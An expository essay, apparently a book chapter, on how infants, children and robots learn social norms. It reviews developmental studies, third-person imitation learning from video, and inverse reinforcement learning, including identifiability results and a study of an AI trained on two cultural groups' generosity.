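By the age of three, children have heard a lot about how people should behave. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, tested whether infants connect conformity with approval before they can follow such talk. They showed 11-month-olds in Leipzig cartoons in which one character knocked two balls together. A second did the same and joined the first, who greeted it happily. A third then either knocked the balls together too or threw them in the air, and went over to the pair. The pair either welcomed it or made angry noises and turned away.

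Pupils widen when people are surprised. The infants' pupils were wider when the pair rejected a character that had copied them or welcomed one that had not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019) in a sample of 29. This suggests that the infants expected approval for conformity and disapproval for deviation. If they had been reacting only to new sights, their pupils should have been widest when the third character did something new and the pair showed anger for the first time.

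There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers excluded another 15 infants because the eye-tracker had recorded too little usable data. To keep more trials, they also changed their registered plan and measured the pupils' resting size over two seconds instead of half a second. They found no corresponding effect on how long the infants looked at the final scene. After what happened to the hill-climbing experiments, a single result of this size needs to be repeated independently.

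The infants may also have understood the cartoons as being about friendship, expecting characters to like others who resemble them without thinking that anyone had broken a rule. Köster and Hepach used angry faces and growls to make the rejection as much like a reprimand as they could, but a snub can look like that too. Even if the infants expected a reprimand, they may not have thought it was deserved. In that case, they would have learned what tends to happen to those who act differently, which is useful for a newcomer to any group to know.

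The 18-month-olds in the 2019 study fall between these infants and the three-year-olds. They tended to correct a partner who changed what he or she was doing in a shared activity. Schmidt and colleagues attributed this to the shared activity itself, and thought that children come to see norms as general standards only in their third year.

### A neighbourhood in eleven pictures

Older children can learn what people in one place do without changing their minds about what is right. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), Schroeder, Darling and Blake studied 99 children aged 9 to 11 from the Boston area. Children's generosity in sharing begins to differ more between societies at this age, according to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026).

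The children took part online at home. They first said how many people in their own neighbourhood would do things such as recycle or drop litter, and divided 13 coins between themselves and an anonymous child who lived there. The coins they kept counted towards a prize. Then they saw 11 scenes from "Neighborhood X". Half the children saw a woman cleaning graffiti off a wall, a man clearing up after his dog and a girl waiting her turn for the slide. The others saw the same people spraying the graffiti, leaving the mess and jumping the queue. Afterwards the children answered the same questions about Neighborhood X and divided 13 coins with a child from there.

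The children who had seen the bad behaviour expected about half the residents to behave badly, and only a minority to behave well. They also expected bad behaviour that the pictures had not shown, such as keeping a neighbour's misdelivered parcel. They gave a median of 5 coins to the child from Neighborhood X, while those who had seen the good behaviour gave 6. The one-coin difference was statistically reliable, and no picture had shown anyone dividing money. Children whose opinion of the two neighbourhoods differed more also changed their gifts more, although this accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation.

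At the end, the children could help the researchers by putting words into code. Those who had seen the bad neighbourhood helped about as much as the others. How much the children helped was related to how they saw their own neighbourhood, so the slideshow seems to have changed their behaviour only towards Neighborhood X. But helping a researcher is very different from sharing coins, so a stronger test would have had the children share again with a child from a third neighbourhood.

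The slideshow also left the children's own views of right and wrong unchanged. A ten-year-old could conclude that people in Neighborhood X keep other people's parcels, give a child there a little less, and still think it wrong to keep a parcel. By contrast, children did condemn a Hibble for its choice of toy. But nearly all the children who saw the slideshow gave the most proper answers before and after it, which left little room to detect a change. The researchers also asked only what the children themselves thought acceptable, not what they believed the residents approved of. The study is therefore good evidence that children infer descriptive norms quickly, but it provides little evidence about injunctive norms.

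Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the children may instead have given less because they regarded the residents as outsiders or wanted to punish them. Nearly all the children were white, most came from well-off families, and they already thought their own neighbours behaved very well. Those who saw the good version of Neighborhood X gave no more than they had given at home. It is still unclear whether a slideshow can also make children more generous.

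### Benefits and costs of assuming a rule

A single act provides almost no evidence about whether a rule exists. Suppose there are two ways to fold a towel, and a care assistant sees a colleague use the first. If she has no idea which way a rule would require, the chance of seeing the first way is one half, whether there is a rule or people fold as they please. She has learned what the rule would probably be, but she has no more reason than before to think there is one. By the same reasoning, a child who becomes sure of a rule after one neutral demonstration must have expected a rule from the start.

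More observations do help. Suppose that 95 per cent of people obey a rule where one exists. After *n* colleagues have independently folded the same way, the odds that there is a rule grow by a factor of (0.95ⁿ + 0.05ⁿ) / (2 × 0.5ⁿ). This factor is 1 for one colleague, 1.8 for two and 23.5 for six. An observer who began by thinking a rule only 10 per cent likely would need to see six colleagues before reaching 70 per cent, while one who began at 70 per cent would need to see only one, to learn which way to fold.

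The second observer learns real rules much faster, but will also believe in many that do not exist. If only one in ten such habits is really a rule, this observer will soon hold about nine imaginary rules for every real one. Whether the faster learning is worth the extra errors depends on the surroundings and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Adults use most of the objects around a small child, such as spoons, buttons and light switches, in a conventional way. Following an imaginary rule about towels wastes a few seconds, while breaking a real one may bring a sanction. An imaginary rule does more harm when the child starts enforcing it, because it then burdens other people.

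The three-year-olds in the 2011 experiment were selective about assuming a rule, since they protested far less when the adult seemed to improvise. This is sensible, because people seldom hesitate over something that everyone around them does every day. But confidence is an imperfect guide to whether a rule exists, because someone may fold towels confidently out of personal habit.

An observer can discard an imaginary rule after seeing people ignore it without anyone minding. Children disapprove less of unconventional Hibbles as they get older, perhaps partly because they have had such experiences, although their reasoning also changes in other ways. But children can only correct a rule this way if they meet people who behave differently, and a child who has watched only one household may never see anyone fold a towel another way.

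## Copying a task seen from another viewpoint

A robot that watches an adult fold a towel needs a way to translate what it sees into its own movements before it can copy the fold, let alone learn whether the household has a rule about folding. The robot may have a two-fingered gripper, a camera at chest height and an arm that bends where a human arm does not, whereas children have hands like the adult's and can usually tell which of their own movements would do the same job.

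When a person steers a robot's arm by hand or operates it by remote control, the robot records what its camera saw and what its motors did at each moment. It can then learn to give the same commands whenever it sees a similar image, which researchers call behavioural cloning. A film of a person folding a towel is harder to learn from because it contains no motor commands, shows the towel from across the table instead of from above the hands, and doesn't show how hard the person is pulling. Learning from demonstrations without the demonstrator's viewpoint or a record of their actions is called third-person imitation learning.

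### The correspondence problem

Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, pointed out that we can only say one agent has copied another if we have some way of matching the two. Even two people can be matched in more than one way. If a demonstrator facing the learner raises her left arm, the learner could copy her by raising the left arm or, as in a mirror, the right. If she opens a box of chocolates without tearing the paper, copying her may or may not require keeping the paper intact.

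Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define correspondence exactly in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*. A state is a condition of an agent's body and surroundings. A correspondence consists of a list Φ of pairs of states and a list Ψ of pairs of action sequences. Each pair matches one of the learner's with one of the demonstrator's that counts as equivalent. Equivalent actions from equivalent states must lead to equivalent states. Formally, if (x, y) is in Φ and (s, t) is in Ψ, then (xs, yt) must be in Φ, where xs is the state the learner reaches by doing s in state x, and yt is the state the demonstrator reaches by doing t in state y. Ψ pairs whole sequences because a robot may need three separate movements to match one turn of a human wrist.

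To solve the correspondence problem, a learner divides what it saw into action sequences t₁ to tₖ, which took the demonstrator through states y₁ to yₖ. It then has to find a correspondence and carry out sequences s₁ to sₖ of its own, passing through states x₁ to xₖ, so that this total is as small as possible:

d((y₁, t₁), (x₁, s₁)) + … + d((yₖ, tₖ), (xₖ, sₖ))

The function d measures how far each step of the copy is from the original. Someone has to choose d, and that choice determines what counts as a copy. If d compares only actions, a robot succeeds by making perfect folding movements beside the towel, which psychologists would call mimicry. If d compares only states, the robot may fold the towel however it likes, which they call emulation. With k = 1, only the final result matters. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe simulations in which chess pieces imitate one another. A knight can only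 roughly follow a queen's zigzag, and its moves depend heavily on whether the error measure compares the whole path or just the last square. The demonstration alone does not determine which measure is right.

### Training a network to ignore the viewpoint

Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, built a system that learned from camera images without being told which of the demonstrator's states matched its own. They started from a 2016 method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, in which a neural network called a discriminator classifies behaviour as the expert's or the learner's. The learner gets more reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as more likely to be the expert's. This moves the learner's behaviour towards the expert's until, ideally, the discriminator is no more accurate than chance.

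The method fails when the expert and the learner appear in different settings. If every video of the expert shows a red target and every video of the learner shows a green one, the discriminator can tell them apart by colour alone. The learner then gets no reward, however well it performs.

Stadie and colleagues therefore split the discriminator into a part that extracts features from images and a part that classifies them, and added a second classifier that tries to tell the two settings apart. Training then removes the features that the second classifier relies on. The objective is:

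max over π, min over R, D and F, of Σᵢ [ CE(R(σᵢ, σᵢ₊ₙ), cᵢ) + λ · CE(D(G(σᵢ)), dᵢ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The learner's policy |
| F | The feature extractor, which turns image oᵢ into a set of numbers σᵢ = F(oᵢ) |
| R | The classifier that guesses whether the behaviour is an expert's, from two images n frames apart |
| cᵢ | The correct answer for R: expert or not |
| D | The classifier that guesses whether an image comes from the expert's setting or the learner's |
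| dᵢ | The correct answer for D |
| CE | Cross-entropy, an error score: minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave the correct answer |
| G | A step that passes features on to D unchanged, but reverses the sign of the correction that D sends back to F |
| λ | The weight on removing differences between the settings |
| Σᵢ | The sum over all images |

A classifier that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has an error of about 0.11, and one that is guessing between two answers has an error of 0.69. R and D are each trained to lower their own error. Training would ordinarily change F to lower both errors, but G makes F change in ways that raise D's error. F therefore keeps features that reveal skill and discards those that reveal the setting. The policy π is trained to raise R's error by behaving so much like the expert that R classifies it as one. R takes two images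 as input, four frames apart in most of the experiments, because a single image may not show whether an agent is moving towards its goal or just started in a bad place.

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the system mixes stored recordings from the expert's setting with new recordings of the learner and uses them to adjust F, R and D. In the second, the learner acts, receives the probability that R assigns to "expert" as its reward, and adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

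The stored recordings include a non-expert's failures as well as the expert's successes. Without the failures, every recording from the expert's setting would show an expert, so F could hardly remove the signs of the setting without also removing the signs of skill. The method therefore needs examples of the task done badly as well as done well, and someone has to label which are which.

The team tested the system on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to move to a target in a plane, and the demonstrator's setting had a different camera angle and target colour. In the second, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and the length of the arm also differed. In both tasks, the camera angle differed by about 40 degrees. The third task was to balance a pendulum, and only the colour of the pole differed.

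The learner found reasonable policies on all three tasks, after an unstable start. Removing the setting's features was essential on each task, while the second image helped only slightly. Imitation from the learner's own viewpoint did better, as expected, but the third-person method was competitive. A policy trained on first-person data and moved unchanged to the other setting failed badly.

Training failed on the pendulum task when the camera angle changed, because the remaining features contained too little information. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a target point in the scene. Choosing the weight λ involves the same trade-off on every task. If λ is too low, the features still reveal the setting, and if it is too high, training removes information that R needs.

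### Proofs, traffic and camera positions

Three later papers extended this work. Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, studied a case simple enough for mathematical proof. In their example, the learner knows everything about a video game on an old monitor, including what an expert would do on every screen. It then sees recordings, without the key presses, of the expert playing on a new, brighter monitor, and has to work out which bright screen matches which dim one.

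The learner can match new screens to old ones by the order in which screens follow one another. If a new screen comes up 3 per cent of the time and nearly always leads to the same two others, it probably corresponds to the old screen with the same pattern. Zweig and Bruna proved that the number of observations needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of possible screens, as long as the pattern is distinctive enough. Screens that the expert rarely visits may remain unmatched, and the possible error from ignoring them grows in proportion to the total number of screens.

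They also proved that a learner who explores the new monitor without recordings of the expert can have a much harder time. Suppose two halves of the game are mirror images, except that a certain move works 51 per cent of the time in one half and 49 per cent in the other. Telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 moves. A recording of the expert quickly shows which half is which, because the expert only ever enters one. But the proofs require two worlds that are identical apart from their appearance, which Zweig and Bruna concede is too strict in general. A human kitchen and a robot's version of it, for example, differ in more than appearance.

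A self-driving car faces the same difficulty in traffic. It could learn from every vehicle around it, but it has recordings only of its own controls. In *Learning by Watching*, Zhang and Ohn-Bar (2021) had a simulated car redraw its map of the street from another car's viewpoint. Because the learner could not observe the other car's steering and braking commands, they used the series of points that car passed through instead. When the learner drove, a separate controller turned such points into commands.

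The redrawn map can omit whatever the learner could not see. A watched car may brake for a vehicle hidden behind a lorry, and a learner that misses the hidden vehicle might conclude that drivers brake on empty roads. Zhang and Ohn-Bar gave the system a second map marking the areas it could not see. With an hour of driving data, this raised success in regular traffic from 64 to 92 per cent. With ten minutes of data, the system succeeded 52 per cent of the time, while a car that learned only from its own driving reached 46 per cent with an hour. The gain was smaller in some other tests. The method also assumes that the other drivers are experts, so a learner watching real traffic would also copy drivers' bad habits.

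In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Weinberger and colleagues (2023) let the learner choose where to watch from. In their example, a kitchen robot learns to chop vegetables. A side view shows how the knife moves, and a front view shows where the cook's fingers are. They proved that a learner that matches the expert in every view will do as well as the expert, provided that the views together show everything relevant and the value of a performance is a weighted sum of what the views show.

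When value depends on combinations, the guarantee no longer holds, and a learner can match every view perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the cook brings the knife down half the time, at unpredictable moments, and always tucks her fingers in when she does. A robot that watched one session from the side and another from the front could match both and still bring the knife down on outstretched fingers. Many norms concern such combinations. For example, knocking on a resident's door and entering the room are each acceptable, but entering without having knocked is not.

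In 100 simulated grid worlds, choosing views deliberately worked better than choosing them at random for about the first two-thirds of the demonstrations, after which random choice mostly caught up. More recent work treats the choice of view as something to imitate. *ActiveScale* (2026) uses video from head-worn cameras to teach robots where to look as well as how to move, since people shift their heads to find objects and see around obstacles.

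### Robots that learn from video of people

By 2026, researchers were training real robots on video of people doing everyday tasks. Much of this video comes from head-mounted cameras, which partly solve the viewpoint problem by filming from near the demonstrator's eyes. In *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that even this footage does not fully specify how to control a robot, because hands differ from grippers, the robot's camera still sits somewhere else, and images do not fully determine forces. Their survey describes four ways to use such video. Researchers can convert it into robot movements, extract guidance such as hand positions, train a robot's vision on it, or train models that predict what will happen next and infer action-like codes from the changes between frames.

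Ordinary internet video is harder to use than laboratory recordings because people move naturally and nobody has measured where their hands are. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used 532 cooking videos from head cameras as a substitute for internet video. Four or five extra cameras in the room made it possible to calculate the position of the right hand. The researchers combined the videos with robot demonstrations of six tasks, including stacking and pouring, and tested the robot on new objects against new backgrounds.

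With 150 robot demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 12.0 per cent of attempts without the human video and 41.7 per cent with it. With 500 demonstrations, the figures were 53.6 and 66.1 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. Human video is therefore most useful when robot data is scarce. When the researchers estimated hand positions from the head camera alone, as they would have to for real internet video, success with 150 demonstrations fell to 24.7 per cent, still about twice the rate without any video.

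Their best design also departs from the 2017 approach. It has separate components for human and robot movements, rather than making the two kinds of data indistinguishable. When both shared the same components, the success rate was only 17.5 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that a network that cannot distinguish a person from a robot must give both the same movement, which is wrong whenever the two would move differently. This objection applies less to the method of Stadie and colleagues, in which only the judge ignores the setting and the learner finds its own movements by trial and error.

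Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VidAct*, use no robot demonstrations, only one ordinary video per task, shot from any fixed position. Their system, also called VidAct, tracks the object rather than the demonstrator's hands. To learn cup stacking, it estimates the shape of the cups and records how the moving cup travels relative to the stationary one. That path is the same wherever the camera stood. The system then calculates how a gripper holding the cup would have to move, generates hundreds of variations in simulation and trains a policy on them. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, this is emulation, with an error measure that compares only the states of the objects.

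On a real robot in unfamiliar surroundings, the policies stacked cups in 21 of 30 attempts, poured ketchup in 15, hung up a paper bag in 12 and inserted a flower in 10. The overall success rate was 48 per cent, with no demonstrations on a real robot. The conversion from video is less dependable than it appears from these figures, since only 14 of 20 human videos from an online collection produced a simulated task that the robot could complete. People still have to screen the grasps by hand, and the system handles only rigid objects, so it cannot manipulate the towel.

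It is unclear how much video such robots need. *EgoScale* (2026) reports training on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video, with no sign that the benefit was levelling off. Errors in predicting human actions fell by about the same amount each time the quantity of video doubled, and those errors strongly predicted how well real robots performed. The training also used a small amount of matched human and robot data. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes robots that learned each task from minutes of first-person video, with no robot data. A few minutes of clean recordings may be enough for the one task they were made for, whereas *EgoScale* aimed at skills that carry over to new tasks and different robot hands.

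### A nurse's route through a ward

Suppose that all of these technical problems are solved and a hospital wants a robot to push a linen trolley to a cupboard at the far end of a ward. The robot learns from recordings of one nurse making the trip 20 times. The recordings contain the first two columns of this table, but not the third:

| What the nurse did | Trips | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned her hands at the door | 20 of 20 | A rule for everyone who enters |
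| Waited near bed 3 until a colleague opened the curtain | 20 of 20 | A rule that protects patients' privacy |
| Passed the desk on the left | 20 of 20 | Habit |
| Went up to bed 6 and checked the drip | 20 of 20 | Her job as a nurse |

A perfect copy of the trajectory includes all four. The robot would squeeze past on the left of the desk when someone had parked a wheelchair there, much as children copying someone who opens a box keep the useless steps. It would also stop at bed 6, beside a patient it can't help. Cleaning hands is a different kind of problem because the robot has no hands. It could hold its gripper under the dispenser, but that would copy the movement without serving its purpose. Wiping down the trolley handle might be the equivalent, but nobody could choose it without knowing that the rule is meant to prevent infection.

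Each method in this section would fail differently. A discriminator like the one from 2017 would lower the robot's reward for passing the desk on the right, because it can use any consistent difference between the robot and the nurse to tell them apart. Its second classifier would make matters worse. The nurse's uniform appears only in her recordings, so training would tend to remove it from the features, even though it is the best clue that checking the drip is a nurse's task. A system that tracked only the trolley, as VidAct tracks a cup, would leave out the hand-cleaning and would stop near bed 3 whether the curtain was open or closed.

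Recordings of other people would help with some of this. If half the nurses pass the desk on the right, the robot can treat either side as acceptable. But every nurse checks the drip, so the robot would need to watch porters to learn that people with other jobs walk past it. If the robot inferred the nurse's goal instead of copying her path, it could also choose its own way around the desk.

It is even harder to interpret what the nurse never did. One morning a bed blocks the corridor, and the only other way to the cupboard is through a side room. She never went through that room on her 20 trips. It may be an isolation room that nobody is allowed to enter, or she may have had no reason to go that way.

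## Inferring what people value from their behaviour

To find its own way through the ward, the hospital robot would need to know the nurse's reasons as well as her route. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) expresses such reasons as a reward function, which the robot can then use to plan actions suited to its own body and surroundings.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized the problem in 2000. Their method assumed that people always act optimally given their reward function, but most later methods allow for mistakes.

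### The noisy-choice model

Suppose a commuter often passes strangers struggling to carry a pram up the station steps. Stopping to help takes time and effort, which he counts as a loss of 2 points, and an observer wants to know how many points helping is worth to him. He stops 3 times out of 10. If he always did what was best by his own standards, he would stop every time or never, unless helping was worth exactly 2 points to him, which would leave him indifferent.

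The usual solution is to assume that people are more likely to choose better options, without being certain to. If ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its total reward, the probability that the person follows it is:

P(ξ) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ξ′))

The sum covers every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have followed. The number β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the best one becomes almost certain. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits this idea of a "noisily expert" person to Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008).

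The commuter has only two options. If helping is worth *w* points to him, stopping scores *w* − 2 and walking on scores 0, so:

P(help) = exp(β(w − 2)) / [exp(β(w − 2)) + 1]

Setting this to 0.3 gives w = 2 − 0.85/β. If β is 1, helping is worth about 1.15 points to him. If β is 0.5, it is worth about 0.31. If β is 0.3, it is worth −0.82, so he seems to dislike helping. All three estimates come from the same ten occasions and differ only in how reliable the observer assumes he is.

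Ten occasions are not many, so a careful observer would keep several values of *w* in play. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the reward function R seemed beforehand, and P(behaviour | R) comes from the noisy-choice model. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the observer multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1. If *w* can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all four seemed equally plausible at first, these are the probabilities after the ten occasions:

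| Worth of helping | If β is 1 | If β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 41% |
| 1 | 56% | 36% |
| 2 | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% |

Watching the commuter on a thousand occasions would narrow each column to a single value without showing which column was right. Seeing him when he would lose a different number of points by helping would be more useful. With a loss of 3 points, he would stop 14 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 21 per cent if it is 0.5. But the observer has to know the losses independently. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that multiplying all the rewards by a constant can leave behaviour unchanged if the noise grows to match.

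Realistic reward functions have many parts, and an algorithm usually finds them by trial and correction. It starts with a guess, calculates how often someone with that reward function would do each thing, and compares this with what the person did. With β at 1 and a first guess of *w* = 2, the commuter would stop five times in ten. He stopped three times, so the algorithm lowers *w* and tries again until the predicted and observed rates match at *w* = 1.15.

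*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travellers' route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model weighs things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of inverse reinforcement learning.

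### Mistakes or hidden reasons

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their models, which Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's work in 1973 and Rust's in 1987, people always choose what is best for them, but the observer can't see everything that affects the choice. The commuter may be late for work one day and have a sore back the next. If such hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, his choices look exactly like those of someone who makes random mistakes.

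The ten observations fit both interpretations equally well, but the difference matters once a machine acts on the result. With β at 1, helping is worth 1.15 points to the commuter, less than the 2 points he loses by helping, so a machine that maximised his inferred reward would never help anyone. If his choices were noisy because he made mistakes, his three kind acts were the mistakes, and the machine is right not to repeat them. If he had hidden reasons, helping was best on those three occasions, and the machine ought to find out what was different about them.

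The observer can also infer the wrong values if it leaves out some of the reasons for people's behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints. If the commuter was looking at his phone and didn't notice four of the prams, the observer will mistake his inattention for indifference.

### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

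Even with the right β, the right choice model and unlimited data, an observer can't narrow the possibilities to one reward function, a problem called partial identifiability. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved which reward functions remain possible. Their results cover people who discount the future, so that a point received one step later is worth γ points now, where γ is between 0 and 1.

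They found two kinds of change to a reward function that never show in noisy behaviour. One is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ(s) to every situation *s* and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example of the care assistant who carries tea past the lounge, Φ could be 10 in the lounge and 0 everywhere else, with γ set to 0.9. The altered function would then give her 9 extra points for entering the lounge and take away 10 when she leaves a minute later. Because γ discounts later points, losing 10 when she leaves is equivalent to losing 9 when she enters, so the changes cancel out. She would behave just as before, though anyone who read the altered function might think she loved walking into the lounge and hated leaving it.

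The second change moves reward between the outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose residents accept half of the assistant's offers of tea. She may get 4 points when a resident accepts and none when one refuses, or 2 points either way. Both average 2 points per offer, so she behaves the same. But in the first case she wants residents to have tea, and in the second she wants them to be asked. Outcomes that never occur can have any reward. If the side room on the nurse's ward was locked on all 20 of her trips, her behaviour cannot show what going through it would be worth.

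Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions produce the same noisy behaviour exactly when they differ only by these two kinds of change. More data of the same kind cannot tell such reward functions apart, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also emphasises.

The ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine acts in the environment where it learned, because all the remaining functions rank every policy in the same order. An observer who assumes perfect choices learns less than one who allows for lapses. If a colleague always takes the corridor around the sleeping residents, the first observer can conclude only that the penalty *p* for disturbing them is at least 2. The second can estimate the penalty from how often she lapses. If she cuts through the lounge one time in ten and β is 1, *p* is about 4.2.

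The guarantee fails when the environment changes. In a home where residents accept nine offers of tea in ten, an offer is worth 3.6 points if only acceptance counts, but still 2 if asking is what counts. A different discount factor can cause even larger errors. Raising Φ in the lounge to 10,000 still has no effect on behaviour when γ is 0.9. But if the machine then plans with γ at 0.91, it loses 100 points for a one-minute visit to the lounge, far more than the 10 it gets for delivering the tea. Skalse and Abate proved that no method based on the standard choice models can rule out such errors, however small the change in γ or in the consequences of actions.

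These are worst cases, and few algorithms would choose a function that gives 10,000 points for entering a lounge when a simpler one fits equally well. Observing people in several environments also reduces the ambiguity, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021. If the assistant works in two homes where residents accept tea at different rates, an observer can begin to tell whether she cares about asking residents if they want tea or about them drinking it.

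### Which errors in the choice model are harmless

So far the observer has had the right choice model, but no simple formula fully describes how people turn values into actions. The mismatch between the assumed link and the true one is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate also worked out which mismatches an observer can afford when assuming noisy choices:

| What the observer gets wrong | What happens to the learned reward function |
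|---|---|
| Only the value of β | It still ranks all policies correctly in the same environment |
| The pattern of mistakes, when the best action is still the most common one in every situation | It still identifies the best policies there, but may rank the others wrongly |
| The discount factor, or what actions lead to | It may be badly wrong, even if the error is tiny |

An observer who assumes perfect choices has no such margin, because no mismatch at all is guaranteed to be harmless.

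Using a wrong β changed the worth of helping from 1.15 to 0.31, but both figures are below the cost of 2, so both imply that walking on is better for the commuter. The error would matter if a lighter pram cost only 1 point to carry, because he should then help if helping is worth 1.15 and walk on if it is worth 0.31. Getting β wrong therefore doesn't affect predictions of which option he prefers on these steps, but it does distort estimates of how much he cares about strangers.

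The second row of the table excludes people whose mistakes are systematic. Someone who wants to help but usually loses his nerve will mostly walk on, and the observer will conclude that he prefers not to help. Adding more psychology to the choice model reduces such errors. For instance, people tend to discount the future differently than standard IRL assumes, and some researchers have built that into their methods.

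A machine might instead try to learn the choice model and the values together. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough, because behaviour always has unsatisfactory explanations that satisfy this preference equally well. The commuter's record, for example, also fits a β of −1, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. Helping would then be worth 2.85 points to him, and he ought to do it every time.

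Small errors in the observed frequencies can also cause large errors in the inferred rewards, even when the model is right. The proof relies on cases where people hardly care which option they choose, so this is less worrying when preferences are strong. Skalse and Abate also note in their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that some of the negative results may disappear if the observer knows in advance that the reward function has a restricted form. The proofs are a good reason to test a learned reward function before relying on it in a new setting, but they don't show that most such functions will fail.

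### Adopting, serving or respecting a value

A machine that has inferred what someone values still has to decide what to do about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee. The robot should not start wanting coffee itself. As in Russell's proposal, its only aim would be to serve the person, so learning that they want coffee would change what it does but not its aim.

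Serving what people value is enough with coffee, but a robot in a care home should treat knocking differently. If it learned that staff value knocking and only helped them do it, it might hold the trolley while they knocked and then enter rooms unannounced itself. It has to adopt the norm and knock too. There are other values it only has to respect. If a resident likes to bet on horses, the robot need not bet or place her bets for her, but it should not hide the racing pages.

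The same behaviour can fit several rewards that differ in whom they refer to. A resident who makes herself coffee might value "I have coffee", "this resident has coffee" or "everyone here has coffee".

Serving someone also requires more exact knowledge than copying them. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two items of office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose paperclips are worth 0.52 points to the person and staples 0.48. The person's best choice is two paperclips. A robot that copied this preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 points, although 50 of each would be worth 50. The person's choice showed which item they valued more, but the robot also needed to know how much more. A helper usually has different abilities from the person it helps, so it faces the problem of transfer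 even in the setting where it observed that person.

### An AI trained on two groups' generosity

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether a machine can learn a whole group's values in this way. They studied 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivistic on average.

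The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions. The chef on the right has to walk much further to fetch them, but the chef on the left can pass onions over a "cooperation bridge", which leaves less time for making soup. Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. Their partner was always a computer program, though they did not know this. When the program played on the right, it called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

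In the first round, White participants shared 0.14 onions per soup they delivered and Latino participants shared 0.24, a statistically reliable difference. In the second round, the program gave onions to half the participants, chosen at random. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others' sharing barely changed.

The researchers trained their AI on the first round only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short trips, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Only 476 trips ended at the bridge. An IRL algorithm then adjusted a neural network's rewards until an agent trained on them moved through the kitchen much as the participants had. The network calculated rewards from 18 numbers describing the game, such as the player's position and whether the other chef had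 an onion. They trained one network on each group, one on only the generous trips, and one on only the selfish trips.

On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.08 to the White-trained agent and 0.27 to the Latino-trained one. It was worth 0 to the agent trained on purely selfish trips and 1 to the agent trained on purely generous trips. The method therefore recovered the order the researchers had seen in people's behaviour.

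They then tested whether these values would carry over to six rearranged kitchens, where sharing took fewer steps than cooking, more steps, or about the same number. Without further training, the Latino-trained agent had a higher "sharing ratio" in all six. This ratio compares the average reward that the learned function gives to sharing with the average it gives to cooking. Counting the onions an agent passed would give more direct evidence.

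The last test involved donating money instead of cooking. An agent with 5 units of money and a larger income could keep its money or donate 1 unit at a time to a poorer agent, which started with 2 units. Both had to pay expenses of 1 or 2 units at every step. The researchers reused the numbers from the cooking game, replacing "onions in pot" with "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource". The Latino-trained agent donated more often over 100 runs of 100 steps.

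That result follows almost directly from the set-up. People decided by hand that money should take the place of onions, and an agent that gets 0.27 points when another has money will normally give more than one that gets 0.08. The researchers did not ask any White or Latino participants to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents' behaviour resembles theirs. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running this test with people, and note that people may behave differently when a game is framed in terms of a local custom. Maasai men did when researchers presented a standard trust game as traditional gift-giving.

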